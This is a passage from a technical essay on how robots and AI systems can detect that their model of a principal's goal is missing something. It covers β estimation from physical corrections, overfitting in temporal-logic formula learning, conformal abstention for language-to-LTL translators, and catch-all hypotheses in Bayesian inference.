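Here *u* is the actual push and *u** is the smallest push that would have changed the known features by the same amount. The constant *k* is the number of dimensions in which the person can push, and λ is a weight on effort. Someone who wants the cup lower and pushes straight down gets a high β̂. Someone who pushes mostly sideways may also move the cup a little closer to the table, but gets a low β̂ because the push took much more effort than that change required. Lowering the cup was probably not their goal.

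Another 12 people made corrections while the robot recorded them without learning. β̂ was significantly higher when the robot's model included the feature that the person was trying to correct (p = 0.0017). Pushes meant to correct features outside the model still noticeably changed the features in it, so a robot that learned from every push would have made false inferences. From these recordings, the researchers estimated how β̂ is distributed when the model can explain a push and when it cannot. In later trials, the robot used these distributions to set how much it learned from each push.

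The final user study compared this robot with one that learned fully from every correction. Twelve participants, ten of them with a technical background, used both versions on four tasks without knowing how either worked. In two tasks, the robot carried the cup too high above the table, and in the other two it held the cup at the wrong angle. For each kind of error, the robot's model included the relevant feature in one task but not in the other.

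When the feature was missing, the robot that estimated β ended up significantly closer to the desired feature values (p = 0.001), and its weights shifted less along the way (p = 0.0025). When the feature was known, neither measure differed significantly. Participants also reported less unintended learning with the robot that estimated β (p = 0.0046), but they did not rate it significantly better at completing the task or understanding what they wanted.

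This is good evidence that estimating β can prevent a robot from learning the wrong lesson. It is weaker evidence that the method does no harm when the features are adequate, because a study with 12 participants could easily miss a small loss. The robot also had an advantage it would lack in a real home. Its engineers had calibrated it on corrections for which they knew whether the feature was missing, and they had already used the study's features for calibration.

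### Extending β to formulas

Bobu and colleagues mention temporal logic only as one possible way to represent goals, and they did not test their method on it. An extension to formulas could replace the cost with satisfaction, so that the probability of a trace is proportional to exp(β) if the trace satisfies φ and to 1 if it does not. Since a kitchen episode has two possible orders, "glasses first" would then predict its preferred order with probability

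exp(β) / (1 + exp(β)).

This makes β the noise rate on a different scale. A noise rate of 0.1 corresponds to a β of about 2.2, a noise rate of 0.2 to about 1.4, and a noise rate of 0.5 to zero. β for "glasses first" would fall to about 1.4 with the principal who has the tradeoff, and also with a principal who holds the rule but forgets it one time in five. Situational confidence therefore has the same weakness as counting exceptions, and whether the robot raises a flag depends only on where the engineer sets the threshold.

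The flag rule also fails for weak formulas. Every kitchen episode satisfies "no order required", so this formula gives each order a probability of one half whatever β is, and the demonstrations cannot lower its β. The rule raises the flag only when confidence in every candidate is low, so a single formula of this kind could block the flag permanently. An engineer would have to exclude it from the rule.

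β is more informative when traces are longer, because arbitrary behaviour rarely satisfies a demanding formula. The maximum-entropy method of Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues already measures something similar by comparing the demonstrator's success rate with that of random actions. If even the best formula scored little better than chance per demonstration, the robot would have reason to doubt the whole list.

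If the robot had recorded the waiting times, it could also estimate β separately for different situations. In the kitchen, β for "glasses first" would be zero among the ten longest waits and very high among the other 40 episodes. The robot could then identify when its formula fails, which it can't do from a single average of 1.4.

### Grammars that can fit anything

These tests can only work if the formulas on the list can fail. Suppose a principal labels traces as acceptable or unacceptable, and no trace gets both labels. *The Complexity of Learning Linear Temporal Formulas from Examples* (Fijalkow and Lagarde, 2021) shows that if the traces have equal length, a grammar with "next", "and" and "or" always contains a formula that separates them. The formula describes each acceptable trace step by step and joins the descriptions with "or", so no unacceptable trace satisfies it. Its size grows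 with the number of traces and with their length.

Now suppose that the principal accepts one plates-first episode because somebody was waiting, and rejects another because nobody was. The robot still knows only *g* and *p*. If the timing was identical in both episodes, the two traces are the same but carry different labels. No formula can fit that, so the robot has proof that something is missing. But if the plates happened to reach the cupboard at step 2 in the accepted episode and at step 3 in the rejected one, the formula

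X p

separates them perfectly. It requires the plates to be in the cupboard at the second step, which has nothing to do with what the principal cares about. The longer the traces are and the more propositions they contain, the more accidental differences of this kind there are, and the less often two traces will be identical.

Neider and Gavran (2018), in *Learning Linear Temporal Properties*, describe a similar construction and reject it as overfitting. Smaller formulas can overfit too. Bobu and colleagues call this a fundamental problem for their own approach, because in an expressive hypothesis space "there might always be some hypothesis that explains the input". They propose collecting more data, and more varied data, so that no single wrong hypothesis can explain all of it.

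Counting formulas gives an estimate of how much more data a richer grammar needs. With two kinds of step and the operators "next", "eventually", "always", "and" and "or", there are about five million formulas of up to ten symbols. If traces are labelled by coin toss, each formula matches the labels of *m* different traces with probability 1/2^m, so the chance that at least one formula fits them all is at most five million divided by 2^m. With 20 traces, this bound does not rule out an accidental fit, but with 30 the chance of one is below one in 200.

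If we allow 20 symbols instead of ten, the number of formulas rises to about 5 × 10¹⁴, and it takes about 57 labelled traces to make an accidental fit equally unlikely. Each additional symbol multiplies the number of formulas by roughly seven and so requires almost three more labelled traces. These figures are a minimum for real goals, because a wrong formula may be correlated with the right one, as avoiding the laptop was with avoiding the person. Such a formula will keep fitting the data for many more examples than one that fits by luck.

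### Formula size as a warning

If a grammar can fit any data, the useful measure is the size of the fitted formula. Suppose the principal's goal has a formula of 12 symbols and the labels contain no errors. The shortest formula that fits the data may grow as data is added, but it can never exceed 12 symbols, because the true formula always fits.

If the grammar cannot express the goal, there is no such ceiling. Only finitely many formulas have up to 12 symbols, and each disagrees with the goal on at least one trace, so sufficiently varied examples will rule them all out. The same holds for formulas of up to 50 or 500 symbols.

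The rule that somebody must water the plant on every odd-numbered day shows this growth. For episodes of one week, the nested formula

w ∧ XX(w ∧ XX(w ∧ XX w))

has 13 symbols. The corresponding formula has 25 symbols for two weeks and 53 for four, although the goal has not changed.

Missing context has a similar effect. If labels depend on a waiting time that the robot cannot observe, they may be effectively random given what it can observe. By the count above, the chance that any formula of up to 20 symbols fits 60 random labels is below one in 2,000. To keep fitting such labels, the robot would have to lengthen its formula by about one symbol for every three new labels.

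Several things can imitate this warning or suppress it:

- Mistaken labels also make the shortest formula grow, because it has to make room for each mistake. Tolerating some misfits, as the learner of Fahim and colleagues does, can suppress the growth whatever its cause.
- If all the examples are acceptable, a formula that is always true fits them and there is no reason for growth.
- The learner must return the shortest formula, or one close to it. Neider and Gavran's faster algorithm combines small formulas in a decision tree and doesn't guarantee a minimal result, so a large formula may only reflect how it searched.

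### Learners that report failure

Setting a size limit in advance gives a definite answer instead of a warning. Neider and Gavran's exact algorithm checks whether any formula with *n* distinct subformulas fits the labeled examples, starting with *n* = 1. For each *n*, it encodes the question as a large propositional formula. The variables represent which operator or proposition stands at each position of the unknown temporal formula and how the positions are connected, and the constraints require the temporal formula to classify every example correctly. A standard solver either finds a solution, which the algorithm converts back into a temporal formula, or shows that no formula of that size fits.

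In its original form, the algorithm increases *n* until it finds a formula that fits, which it always does because the overfitted formula exists. If the engineer stops the search at *n* = 15, it can end with a proof that no formula of that size or smaller fits. This is a much stronger statement than a low posterior probability because it doesn't depend on a prior or a noise rate, though it does assume that every label is right.

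Restricting the operators can have the same effect as a limit on size. Mascle, Fijalkow and Lagarde (2023), in *Learning temporal formulas from examples is hard*, show that some grammars without negation cannot separate certain samples at all. One such grammar has "eventually", "always", "and" and "or", but no "next". Its formulas cannot detect how many times a state repeats. Consider two episodes in which each step is either "somebody is waiting" or "the plates are away":

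- waiting, plates away
- waiting for ten steps in a row, plates away

If the principal accepts the short wait and rejects the long one, no formula in this grammar fits both labels. An exact learner would report failure, which is correct because the principal's goal depends on a duration that the grammar cannot represent. If we add "next" to the grammar, the learner instead returns a formula that fits both labels but is wrong, "the plates are away at the second step". This formula would reject a wait of two steps, which the principal might not mind.

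A learner that sees only acceptable demonstrations can also find that no formula fits, if it makes a further assumption. The method in *Explaining Multi-stage Tasks by Learning Temporal Logic Formulas from Suboptimal Demonstrations* assumes that the demonstrator is nearly efficient. For each candidate formula, a planner searches for a trajectory that satisfies the formula at a much lower cost than the demonstration. If it finds one, the learner discards the candidate. The method is therefore guaranteed to return the shortest consistent formula "if one exists". If none exists, the true goal may be missing from the grammar, but the cost function may also be wrong, or the demonstrator may have been less efficient than the learner assumed.

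Finding the smallest formula that fits the behaviour can take a long time. Mascle and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-complete for most of the grammars they study, so no known algorithm is fast in every case. An approximation can still show that no short formula fits. For formulas built only from "next" and "and", they give a fast algorithm whose result is at most three times as long as the shortest fitting formula. If it returns a formula of 60 symbols, no formula of this kind with fewer than 20 can fit.

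A formula within the size limit can also fit every example and still be wrong. Ten Cate, Fisman and Ohayon (2026) point out that no finite set of finite traces can distinguish "the glasses reach the shelf eventually" from every formula of the form "the glasses reach the shelf within *n* steps", because the two agree on all the examples when *n* exceeds the length of the longest one. They prove that most fragments of LTL have this problem over finite traces. A size limit rules out some of these rival formulas, since writing a long deadline with "next" takes many symbols.

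## Abstaining when an instruction has no faithful translation

A principal can also state a goal in words, as when the principal in the kitchen tells the robot, "Put the glasses away first if possible, but don't keep anyone waiting too long for the plates." This instruction combines a soft tradeoff with a vague norm, so no LTL formula can express it unless somebody supplies a proposition that already settles both. A program that translates instructions into LTL formulas would probably return one anyway, such as "glasses first". It would do better to abstain, i.e. to return no formula because none is reliable enough.

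### Why translators return a formula for any sentence

Most recent translators are language models, which write a formula one symbol at a time. The probabilities of the possible next symbols add up to one whatever the instruction is, so some symbol is always the most probable, just as some formula always ranked highest in the robot's posterior. A language model could write "this has no translation" instead, but designers often remove that option. *LTLGUARD* (Andresel, Mateis and colleagues, 2026) presents a set of tools that help small language models write valid LTL, including one that blocks every symbol the LTL grammar does not allow next. If this tool uses only that grammar, it also blocks refusals, because a refusal is not a formula.

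LTLGuard's instructions to the model include a refusal sentence, but only for text unrelated to LTL requirements. The kitchen instruction is clearly a requirement about the order of events, so the refusal sentence would not apply.

One benchmark that Andresel and colleagues used contains the sentence "a must always hold, but if is exceeds, it allow two timestamps to recover". They could not work out what it meant, even with the benchmark's reference formula. In one of their two runs, all 36 outputs on this benchmark were valid formulas, including the output for this sentence.

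LTLGuard also checks whether the formulas for a set of requirements contradict one another. This can expose some bad translations, but "glasses first" is consistent, so it would pass.

### Deciding whether to accept a formula

*SCP-NL2TL* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) adds an abstention option to an existing translator. The method treats the translator as a black box and decides in four steps whether to accept its formula.

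1. Screen the instruction. A language model turns each sentence into a vector, so that similar sentences have vectors close together. The method measures the new instruction's average distance D(x) from its nearest neighbors in a reference set. It then compares this distance with those of *m* other familiar instructions: p(x) = (1 + the number of them at least as far away) / (*m* + 1). If p(x) is below 0.05, it abstains without translating. With *m* = 50, this happens when at most one of the 50 is as unusual as the new instruction.
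2. Translate the formula back. GPT-5.2 rewrites the formula in English without seeing the instruction. GPT-5.4 then compares the two sentences and gives marks from 0 to 100 for logical structure, temporal operators, time constraints and overall meaning. The back-translation score is one minus the average mark, expressed as a fraction, so a high score is a bad sign.
3. Repeat the translation. The translator produces five formulas for the same instruction. If the largest group of equivalent formulas has four members, the agreement score is 1 − 4/5 = 0.2. The final score is the average of the agreement score and the back-translation score.
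4. Compare the final score with a threshold. The method accepts the formula if the score is at or below the threshold and abstains otherwise.

In one example, the instruction requires that if one fact holds, another holds throughout a period from 3 to 12 time units. The translator attached the period to the whole conditional instead of to the second fact. The marks were 95, 70, 40 and 68, giving a back-translation score of 0.318, and the method rejected the formula. An accepted example in the same logic scored 0.045.

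The threshold comes from conformal risk control, a technique that Angelopoulos and co-workers developed. It requires a calibration set of *n* instructions with reference formulas, so that each translation can count as right or wrong. The user chooses a risk budget α, and the method takes the highest threshold for which

(accepted errors + 1) / (*n* + 1) ≤ α.

With 200 calibration instructions and a budget of 10%, the threshold may let through at most 19 wrong formulas. If even the strictest threshold lets through more than 19, the method abstains on every instruction.

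Wang and colleagues prove that a new instruction then has a probability of at most α of receiving a formula that is both accepted and wrong. The proof assumes that the new example is exchangeable with the calibration examples, meaning that every ordering of the combined set is equally probable. The bound holds on average over possible calibration sets, so the probability for a particular threshold can exceed α.

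This bound limits accepted errors as a share of all instructions, including those on which the method abstains, rather than as a share of accepted formulas. If the method accepts 35% of instructions with an error budget of 10%, up to 29% of the formulas it accepts could be wrong.

### Results in three logics

Wang and colleagues tested the method on LTL and two related logics. Signal temporal logic (STL) adds time intervals and continuous measurements, and SpaTiaL adds spatial relations between objects. For each score, the table reports the probability that a wrong translation scores worse than a right one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The error rates are ranges over three levels of difficulty.

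| Logic | Translations that were wrong | Agreement score | Back-translation score | Both combined | Instructions accepted with a 10% budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| STL | 42–55% | 0.655 | 0.634 | 0.706 | 34.7% |
| LTL | 50–65% | 0.606 | 0.693 | 0.712 | None |
| SpaTiaL | 4–31% | 0.867 | 0.871 | 0.920 | 88.9% |

Results differ between the logics partly because different models did the translating. For SpaTiaL, Wang and colleagues used a Llama 3 model trained for the task. For STL and LTL, they gave GPT-5.2 twenty examples. When they calibrated each difficulty level separately, the method accepted some of the longer LTL instructions at a 10% budget, but still none of the shortest.

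When the test instructions resembled the calibration instructions, the rate of accepted errors, averaged over 100 random splits of the data, stayed below the budget or within about one standard error of it. A more common conformal rule, which controls a different quantity, accepted about 91 wrong formulas per 150 of the shortest LTL instructions at a budget of 5%.

Repeated translations often agreed on a wrong formula. In STL, 37.5% of the translations on which all five attempts agreed were wrong. Every unanimous translation, right or wrong, has an agreement score of zero, so no threshold on agreement alone can reject the wrong ones without also rejecting the right ones. Wang and colleagues calculate that agreement alone could not guarantee any STL budget below about 27%. By their formula, this means 161 of the 600 calibration instructions had a unanimous but wrong translation. Back-translation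 separated right from wrong only weakly among the unanimous cases, at 0.600.

They also calibrated the threshold on STL instructions of one difficulty and tested it on another, which breaks exchangeability. When the calibration instructions had three propositions and the test instructions had four or more, accepted errors rose to 12.3% of instructions, and the screen reduced this to 7.6%. In the reverse direction, the screen hardly reacted, and accepted errors stayed at 15.1%. These numbers need some caution, because the same test reports 13.7% even when the threshold for longer instructions was calibrated on other longer instructions, which is already above the 10% budget.

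### Building a formula through questions

*ConformalNL2LTL* (Sundarsingh, Wang and colleagues, 2025) involves a person when the translator is uncertain. The system builds the formula piece by piece, prompting GPT-4o ten times at each step for the next operator or proposition. It keeps every answer whose frequency is above a calibrated threshold.

If one answer remains, the system adds it to the formula. If several remain, it asks a second model, DeepSeek v3, the same question and keeps only the answers that both models support. If there are still several, the user chooses. The user can also stop the translation if none of the remaining answers is right.

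To set the threshold, Sundarsingh and colleagues record how often the models gave the correct piece at each step of each calibration task, and take the lowest frequency for each task. They choose a threshold low enough that the correct piece meets it at every step in the desired share of tasks. If new tasks come from the same distribution and the user always picks the correct answer when it is available, the finished formula is correct with at least the desired probability.

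On robot delivery tasks, with a target of 99%, the system translated 99.2% correctly and asked the user about only 4% of the formulas. Without the second model, it had to ask about 36.5%. On unfamiliar tasks, such as relaying messages or greeting people, only 84.5% of translations succeeded with the same target, but the system asked about just 6% of the formulas. Sundarsingh and colleagues do not report how many failures ended in a halt and how many in a wrong formula, but the system asked for help far less often than it needed to.

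### What counts as a wrong translation

Both methods count a formula as an error if it is not equivalent to the reference, but the choice of reference can be debatable. Andresel and colleagues give the example "every request is followed by a grant", which could mean that the grant comes in the same step, in the next step or at any later step. They conclude that informal requirements have no authoritative ground truth.

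After stored examples resembling the test sentences were removed, LTLGuard produced formulas that matched the single reference for 50% of the benchmark's 36 difficult sentences. Also accepting other plausible readings raised the figure to 63.9%, or five more sentences.

One of the ambiguous sentences is "Whenever a and b do not hold, c holds eventually." Here, "a and b do not hold" can mean that at least one of them is false or that both are. LTLGuard followed whichever reading appeared in a similar stored example, and changing that example's formula changed the translation. Repeated translations could therefore agree because they all copy the same example, even when the sentence is ambiguous.

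The data used by Wang and colleagues has the same problem. In 114 cases, identical instructions have conflicting reference formulas, so a translation that is right for one copy is wrong for the other. A small model trained on the benchmark had an error rate of only about 2%, compared with 48% for GPT-5.2, so GPT-5.2 probably made some of its errors because it didn't follow the benchmark's conventions, not because it misunderstood the instructions.

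The test for equivalence can also be too strict. Wang and colleagues use a checker that allows for differences such as the order of terms. Cosler (2023) treats "a holds until b holds or always a holds" as ambiguous, and there are two obvious ways to bracket it:

(a U b) ∨ G a

a U (b ∨ G a)

These formulas are true on exactly the same traces, but a checker that only reorders and regroups terms would count them as different.

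### Instructions with no correct formula

The kitchen instruction has no correct formula to use as a reference, which is a worse problem than having a debatable one. Sundarsingh and colleagues call a formula correct if exactly the same plans satisfy the formula and the instruction. They allow for instructions with several equivalent correct formulas, but not for instructions with none. Every instruction in both methods' calibration sets has a reference formula, so a stream of household instructions that includes soft tradeoffs is not exchangeable with those sets, and neither method's guarantee applies.

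As a hypothetical example, suppose that 20% of a household's instructions have no faithful translation and the error budget is 10%. Accepted errors on the other 80% can make up as much as 8% of all instructions. If the method also accepts formulas for 35% of the untranslatable instructions, that adds 7 percentage points, raising the maximum to 15%. If it accepts formulas for 89% of them, the maximum is about 26%.

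In principle, conformal risk control can handle such instructions if annotators include them in the calibration set and mark every formula for them as an error. The proof would still work, provided that new instructions are exchangeable with this larger set. With 200 calibration examples, the limit of 19 accepted errors would cover mistranslations and untranslatable instructions together. However, annotators would have to agree on which instructions have no faithful formula. If the scores could not distinguish untranslatable instructions from well-translated ones, the method would have to abstain on nearly everything.

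With the existing calibration, any warning has to come from the screen, the agreement score or the back-translation score. The screen is the least promising because it measures whether an instruction is unusual, not whether LTL can express it. It would probably treat "Put the glasses away first" and "Put the glasses away first if possible" alike because the sentences are so similar. It might reject both, since the STL and LTL benchmarks use placeholders such as "prop_1" where ordinary instructions use words such as "glasses" and "plates".

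The agreement score helps if the translator handles "if possible" inconsistently, for example by dropping it in two attempts and inventing a condition in the other three. But if the translator drops the phrase in all five attempts, the score is zero, which is the best possible score.

Back-translation has the best chance of exposing the loss. Translated back into English, "glasses first" would become a requirement that the plates stay out of the cupboard until the glasses are on the shelf, with no "if possible". The judge still has to treat the missing phrase as a difference, and none of its four marks covers whether a requirement is strict or merely preferred. Suppose it gives 95 for logical structure, 95 for temporal operators and 70 for overall meaning. Its instructions require 100 for time constraints because neither sentence contains any. The back-translation score is then 0.10, and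 if all five translations agree, the final score is only 0.05.

The judge may also detect a difference that is too small to change the decision. In one SpaTiaL example, the instruction required an object to be "strictly inside" a region, and the back-translation used "enclosed". The judge marked this as a partial match, but the method still accepted the formula. That was reasonable here, but a formula that omits "if possible" from the instruction could be accepted in the same way.

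Vague norms are harder still for back-translation. Suppose the translator turns "never keep anyone waiting too long" into

G ¬*waiting_too_long*.

The back-translation would be "nobody ever waits too long", which matches the instruction almost word for word. The translator has moved the vagueness into the name of a proposition, and nobody has defined when that proposition is true. The judge compares only the two sentences, so it has no basis for rejecting the translation.

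As a further safeguard, ConformalNL2LTL lets the user halt the translation, but only when both models leave more than one answer open or when no answer remains. If GPT-4o consistently writes "glasses first", the system never consults the user. Even when it does, it asks about the next symbol, and a user choosing between "eventually" and "not" may not notice that the translation is about to drop "if possible".

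### Goals missing from the instruction

Sometimes the principal says "put the glasses away first" without mentioning that other people may be waiting. The formula "glasses first" is then a faithful translation of the sentence, so the back-translation check would not detect a problem. To discover the missing part of the goal, the system would have to look beyond the wording or ask the principal.

Sikes and Sreedharan (2026), in *Do You Even Know What I Want?*, tested whether language models can do this. They generated planning problems in five standard domains, such as stacking blocks or delivering packages, and removed some of the simulated person's goals from the instructions. The models also received the plan the person expected the robot to follow, which contained clues to the hidden goals. But the person was wrong about the starting situation, so the plan would not work.

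In one experiment, the models had to name all the goals, and none of them asked a question first. This is only weak evidence about how they behave in conversation, because the prompt told them to answer. In another experiment, the models had to ask questions before answering. A different language model, DeepSeek-R1, played the person and had access to the true goals when it replied.

The table gives the share of problems in which two models, Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5, identified every hidden goal without adding a wrong one.

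| Domain | Gemma, no questions | Gemma, after questions | Qwen, no questions | Qwen, after questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 18% | 55% | 27% | 35% |
| Childsnack | 24% | 32% | 25% | 22% |
| Driverlog | 32% | 42% | 45% | 45% |
| Rovers | 29% | 39% | 56% | 52% |
| Satellite | 8% | 9% | 15% | 16% |

Asking questions helped Gemma in every domain, though barely in Satellite, while Qwen showed clear improvement only in Blocksworld. After asking, both models also more often added goals that the person did not have. For Qwen, the average share of answers with added goals rose from 11% to 36%.

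DeepSeek-R1's replies partly explain this. It sometimes listed every goal, which left the other model little to infer. It also sometimes made false statements, such as claiming that the incomplete list of goals was exhaustive. Real people would make different mistakes, and many could not list their goals so precisely.

The hidden goals were also easier to find than the one in the kitchen. Each was a fact that the planning language could express, such as one block standing on another, so the models could have chosen the answer from a finite list. The kitchen goal depends on how much waiting the principal would accept to avoid breakage, which no such list would include.

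## Adding a none-of-these hypothesis and enlarging the grammar

The kitchen robot became nearly certain of "glasses first" because its three formulas had to share all the probability. One possible fix is to add a fourth hypothesis, that the principal's goal is none of the three. Philosophers of science call this a catch-all hypothesis. It can help the robot detect that the right goal is missing, but the robot can't identify that goal without the second fix, which is to enlarge the grammar until it includes the true goal or something close to it.

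### Why "something else" has no likelihood

Statisticians argued about the catch-all hypothesis in a discussion published in 1962 and reprinted in 2015 as Barnard's *The “catch-all” factor*. Leonard Savage proposed completing any list of hypotheses with "something else". George Barnard replied that Bayes' theorem needs the probability of the data under every hypothesis, and nobody knows how probable it is that a penny lands heads under "something else". Savage accepted that this probability would be particularly vague, but he thought the method workable as long as "something else" was improbable.

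The philosopher Wesley Salmon (1990), in *Rationality and Objectivity in Science*, explains why the catch-all's likelihood is so hard to estimate. The catch-all includes every hypothesis that nobody has seriously proposed, including future discoveries. Some of these would make the observed data certain and others would make them very improbable, so assigning one likelihood to the whole collection would require guessing the future history of science. In the kitchen, "something else" likewise includes a principal who weighs delay against breakage, one who alternates between the orders, and one who follows a cookbook's advice.

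The prior is also hard to choose. Savage expected it to be very small. Abner Shimony, who made the catch-all part of his theory of scientific inference in 1970, thought it should be fairly high, because scientists have often had to choose among theories before anyone had conceived of the successful one. Salmon suggests treating priors as estimates of how often hypotheses of a certain kind succeed. A robot's designers could do this by counting how often past goals turned out to lie outside the grammar. Westhofen and colleagues could not completely formalize 38% of the 111 motorway rules they tried. Household goals differ from traffic rules, but the figure suggests that a prior of one in a million would be hard to defend.

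### Random behavior and coins of unknown bias

The simplest way to give the catch-all a likelihood is to treat it as random behavior. In the kitchen, each order would then have probability one half, which the robot already assumes for "no order required". The two hypotheses would make the same predictions, so no demonstration could distinguish them. After 50 demonstrations with ten exceptions, "glasses first" would be favored over each of them by about 1,660 to 1. A principal with an unlisted goal usually behaves in a regular way, so random behavior can describe that person even worse than a wrong formula does.

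A flexible statistical model is a better choice. Suppose that under the catch-all, the principal puts the glasses first with some unknown probability, and every value between 0 and 1 is equally probable at the start. The catch-all is then a coin of unknown bias. If *k* of *n* demonstrations are exceptions, averaging over all possible biases gives the observed sequence the probability

*k*! (*n* − *k*)! / (*n* + 1)!

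"Glasses first" gives the same sequence the probability 0.9ⁿ⁻ᵏ × 0.1ᵏ. The table compares the two probabilities when a fifth of the demonstrations are exceptions. For the last two columns, each of the three formulas has a third of the remaining prior probability.

| Demonstrations | Likelihood of the coin relative to "glasses first" | Posterior of the catch-all, prior 1% | Posterior of the catch-all, prior 10% |
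|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.5 | 1.5% | 14% |
| 50 | 1.3 | 4% | 30% |
| 100 | 8.5 | 20% | 74% |
| 200 | about 500 | 94% | 99% |

The catch-all's posterior rises slowly because it spreads its probability over all biases, including many that fit badly, while "glasses first" assumes one value that is only moderately wrong. Still, including the catch-all makes the robot much less overconfident. With a 10% prior for the catch-all, the posterior of "glasses first" after 50 demonstrations is 70% instead of 99.94%.

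This improvement disappears if the robot also estimates the noise rate. "Glasses first" with an unknown ε between 0 and 0.5 is also a coin of unknown bias, but it excludes the half of the range in which the plates usually go first. The likelihood of the catch-all stays at about half that of this version of "glasses first", however many demonstrations the robot observes.

The result is very different if the catch-all can use a second variable. Suppose that the robot has recorded the waiting times, that the ten exceptions are the ten episodes with long waits, and that the catch-all has one coin for long waits and another for short ones. The first coin has to explain ten plates-first episodes out of ten, and the second 40 glasses-first episodes out of 40. Together they give the data the probability

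1/11 × 1/41 = 1/451,

which is about 1.5 billion times the likelihood of "glasses first". If the robot has to learn where long waits begin, and every possible dividing line between the 50 recorded waits is equally probable, the ratio is still at least 30 million. If only eight of the exceptions fall among the ten long waits, it is about 43,000. At 1.5 billion, the choice of prior hardly matters, since even a prior of one in a million would leave the catch-all thousands of times more probable than "glasses first".

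Adding a second variable to the catch-all helps only if the exceptions depend on it. If the robot splits the episodes by day of the week and the exceptions are equally common in both groups, two coins do worse than one, and the ratio falls from 1.3 to about 0.4.

A catch-all can also be too flexible. A principal can set eight pieces of tableware in 40,320 different orders. Suppose the catch-all starts with a uniform prior over all probability distributions on these orders. Even if the principal used the same order in 71 demonstrations, the catch-all would give that order a probability below 0.2% in the next one. It would need many thousands of demonstrations to learn an obvious habit. For long traces, designers need a model that is flexible about some things and makes assumptions about the rest, and an unlisted goal may violate those assumptions too.

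### Leaving the probability open

Wenmackers and Romeijn (2016), in *New Theory about Old Evidence*, reject the idea that a family of coins could represent the whole catch-all. Such a family assumes a fixed bias and independent tosses, and the catch-all must be wide enough to let us abandon those assumptions later. They propose an "open-minded" version of Bayesian inference in which the catch-all has a positive prior τ but neither τ nor its likelihood x(E) for the evidence E has a definite value. With P₀(H) for the prior that hypothesis H would have if there were no catch-all, the posterior becomes

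P(H | E) = (1 − τ) P₀(H) P(E | H) / [(1 − τ) Σ P₀(H′) P(E | H′) + τ x(E)].

We can't evaluate this expression because it contains two unknown quantities. But if we divide the posterior of one listed hypothesis by that of another, the denominators and the factor (1 − τ) cancel. So after 50 demonstrations, the kitchen robot could still report that "glasses first" is 1,660 times as probable as "no order required", but not that "glasses first" is 99.94% probable, since the true probability could be anything from almost zero up to that value.

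Wenmackers and Romeijn distinguish a vocal version, which carries the unknown symbols through every calculation, from a silent version, which conditions all probabilities on one of the listed hypotheses being true. They recommend a hybrid that stays silent until someone proposes a new hypothesis, then takes its prior from the catch-all's share. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Inductive Logic* uses the example of a newly discovered disease, which gives doctors an additional explanation for a patient's symptoms. That explanation was previously part of the catch-all.

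In Wenmackers and Romeijn's main example, a food inspector orders five dishes at a restaurant and tests them for salmonella. She assumes that 1% of dishes are infected if the kitchen is careful and 20% if it is careless. All five tests are positive, which has a probability of one in ten billion for a careful kitchen and about one in 3,000 for a careless one. If she considers only these hypotheses, she becomes almost certain that the kitchen is careless. But the result is surprising even for a careless kitchen, so she thinks of a third possibility, that her test strips are contaminated, which would make five positive results certain. With equal priors and no further tests, contamination is 3,125 times as probable as a careless kitchen.

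This account describes well how people revise a list of hypotheses, but it gives no estimate of how probable it is that every formula on the robot's list is wrong. The robot needs some such estimate to decide whether to act on "glasses first" at all. Barnard pointed out that likelihoods provide odds for one hypothesis against another, but not "as against the rest of the universe", and conditional probabilities have the same limitation. The coin model's estimate is questionable, and open-minded Bayesian inference provides none. Designers could repeat the calculation with several priors and several flexible models, and trust "glasses first" only if it does well under all of them.

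*On the Truth-Convergence of Open-Minded Bayesianism* (Sterkenburg and de Heide, 2021) shows that if new hypotheses keep arriving, none of the versions described above is guaranteed to converge on correct predictions, even after the true hypothesis has joined the list. Convergence is guaranteed if only finitely many hypotheses arrive, but it can fail under an endless stream of false hypotheses fitted to the past data. Suppose a coin lands heads 90% of the time. After ten tosses, a hypothesis constructed afterwards to predict the exact sequence so far needs a prior of only about 1/200 to get a posterior above 10%. If it is wrong about the next toss, it distorts the forecast, and the next overfitted hypothesis can do the same.

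Their remedy limits the total prior available to new hypotheses and assigns each one the same likelihood for past observations as the system's own earlier forecasts, so a new hypothesis can gain only by predicting better from then on. In the kitchen example, suppose somebody is waiting in one episode out of five, the principal always puts the plates first when somebody is waiting, and an engineer adds the formula "plates first if somebody is waiting, otherwise glasses first" after 50 demonstrations. If the new formula has a prior of 1%, its posterior also starts at 1%. Each later episode with somebody waiting multiplies its odds against "glasses first" by nine, so after three such episodes, or about 15 more demonstrations, it leads by roughly 7 to 1. If it had been scored on its own predictions for the first 50 demonstrations, it would have led by about 35 million to 1 immediately.

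The better policy depends on where the formula came from. If a program searched thousands of formulas for one that fits the 50 demonstrations, the good fit is weak evidence for the formula, which should be tested on new demonstrations. If the engineer knew about the waiting guests from another source, ignoring the old demonstrations would waste good evidence. The food inspector's case falls between these two. The five positive tests prompted her to think of contaminated strips, but strips do get contaminated, and she could have thought of that beforehand.

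### Formulas with degrees

Extensions of LTL can add some missing goals to the list. In *Formalizing and reasoning about quality* (2013), Almagor, Boker and Kupferman introduced LTL[F], a logic in which a formula has a value between 0 and 1 instead of being true or false. Their *Discounting in LTL* (2014) added operators whose value falls with time. A discounting function η starts at or below 1 and decreases towards 0, for example η(i) = 0.8ⁱ. Let *p* mean that the plates are in the cupboard. If they get there after *i* steps and stay there, the formula F_η *p*, a discounted "eventually", has the value η(i). A trace scores 0.64 if this takes two steps and 0.41 if it takes four.

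The other connectives also become arithmetic. "Not" subtracts the value from 1, "or" takes the larger of two values, and "and" takes the smaller. These operations are not enough to express a soft tradeoff, because when "and" takes the smaller value, a gain on one side can never make up for a loss on the other. In the kitchen, the second job finishes at the same moment whichever job goes first, so "F_η *g* and F_η *p*" gives both orders the same value.

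Averaging solves this problem. With ⊕ for the average of two values and *h* for "somebody is waiting for the plates" at the start, consider

(F_μ g) ⊕ (h → F_η p),

where μ(i) = 0.9ⁱ and η(i) = 0.8ⁱ. The formula rewards the robot for putting the glasses away soon and, if somebody is waiting, for putting the plates away soon. The table gives its value for some invented episodes.

| Situation | Glasses first | Plates first |
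|---|---|---|
| Nobody waiting, each job takes two steps | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Somebody waiting, each job takes two steps | 0.61 | 0.65 |
| Somebody waiting, glasses take one step and plates two | 0.71 | 0.68 |

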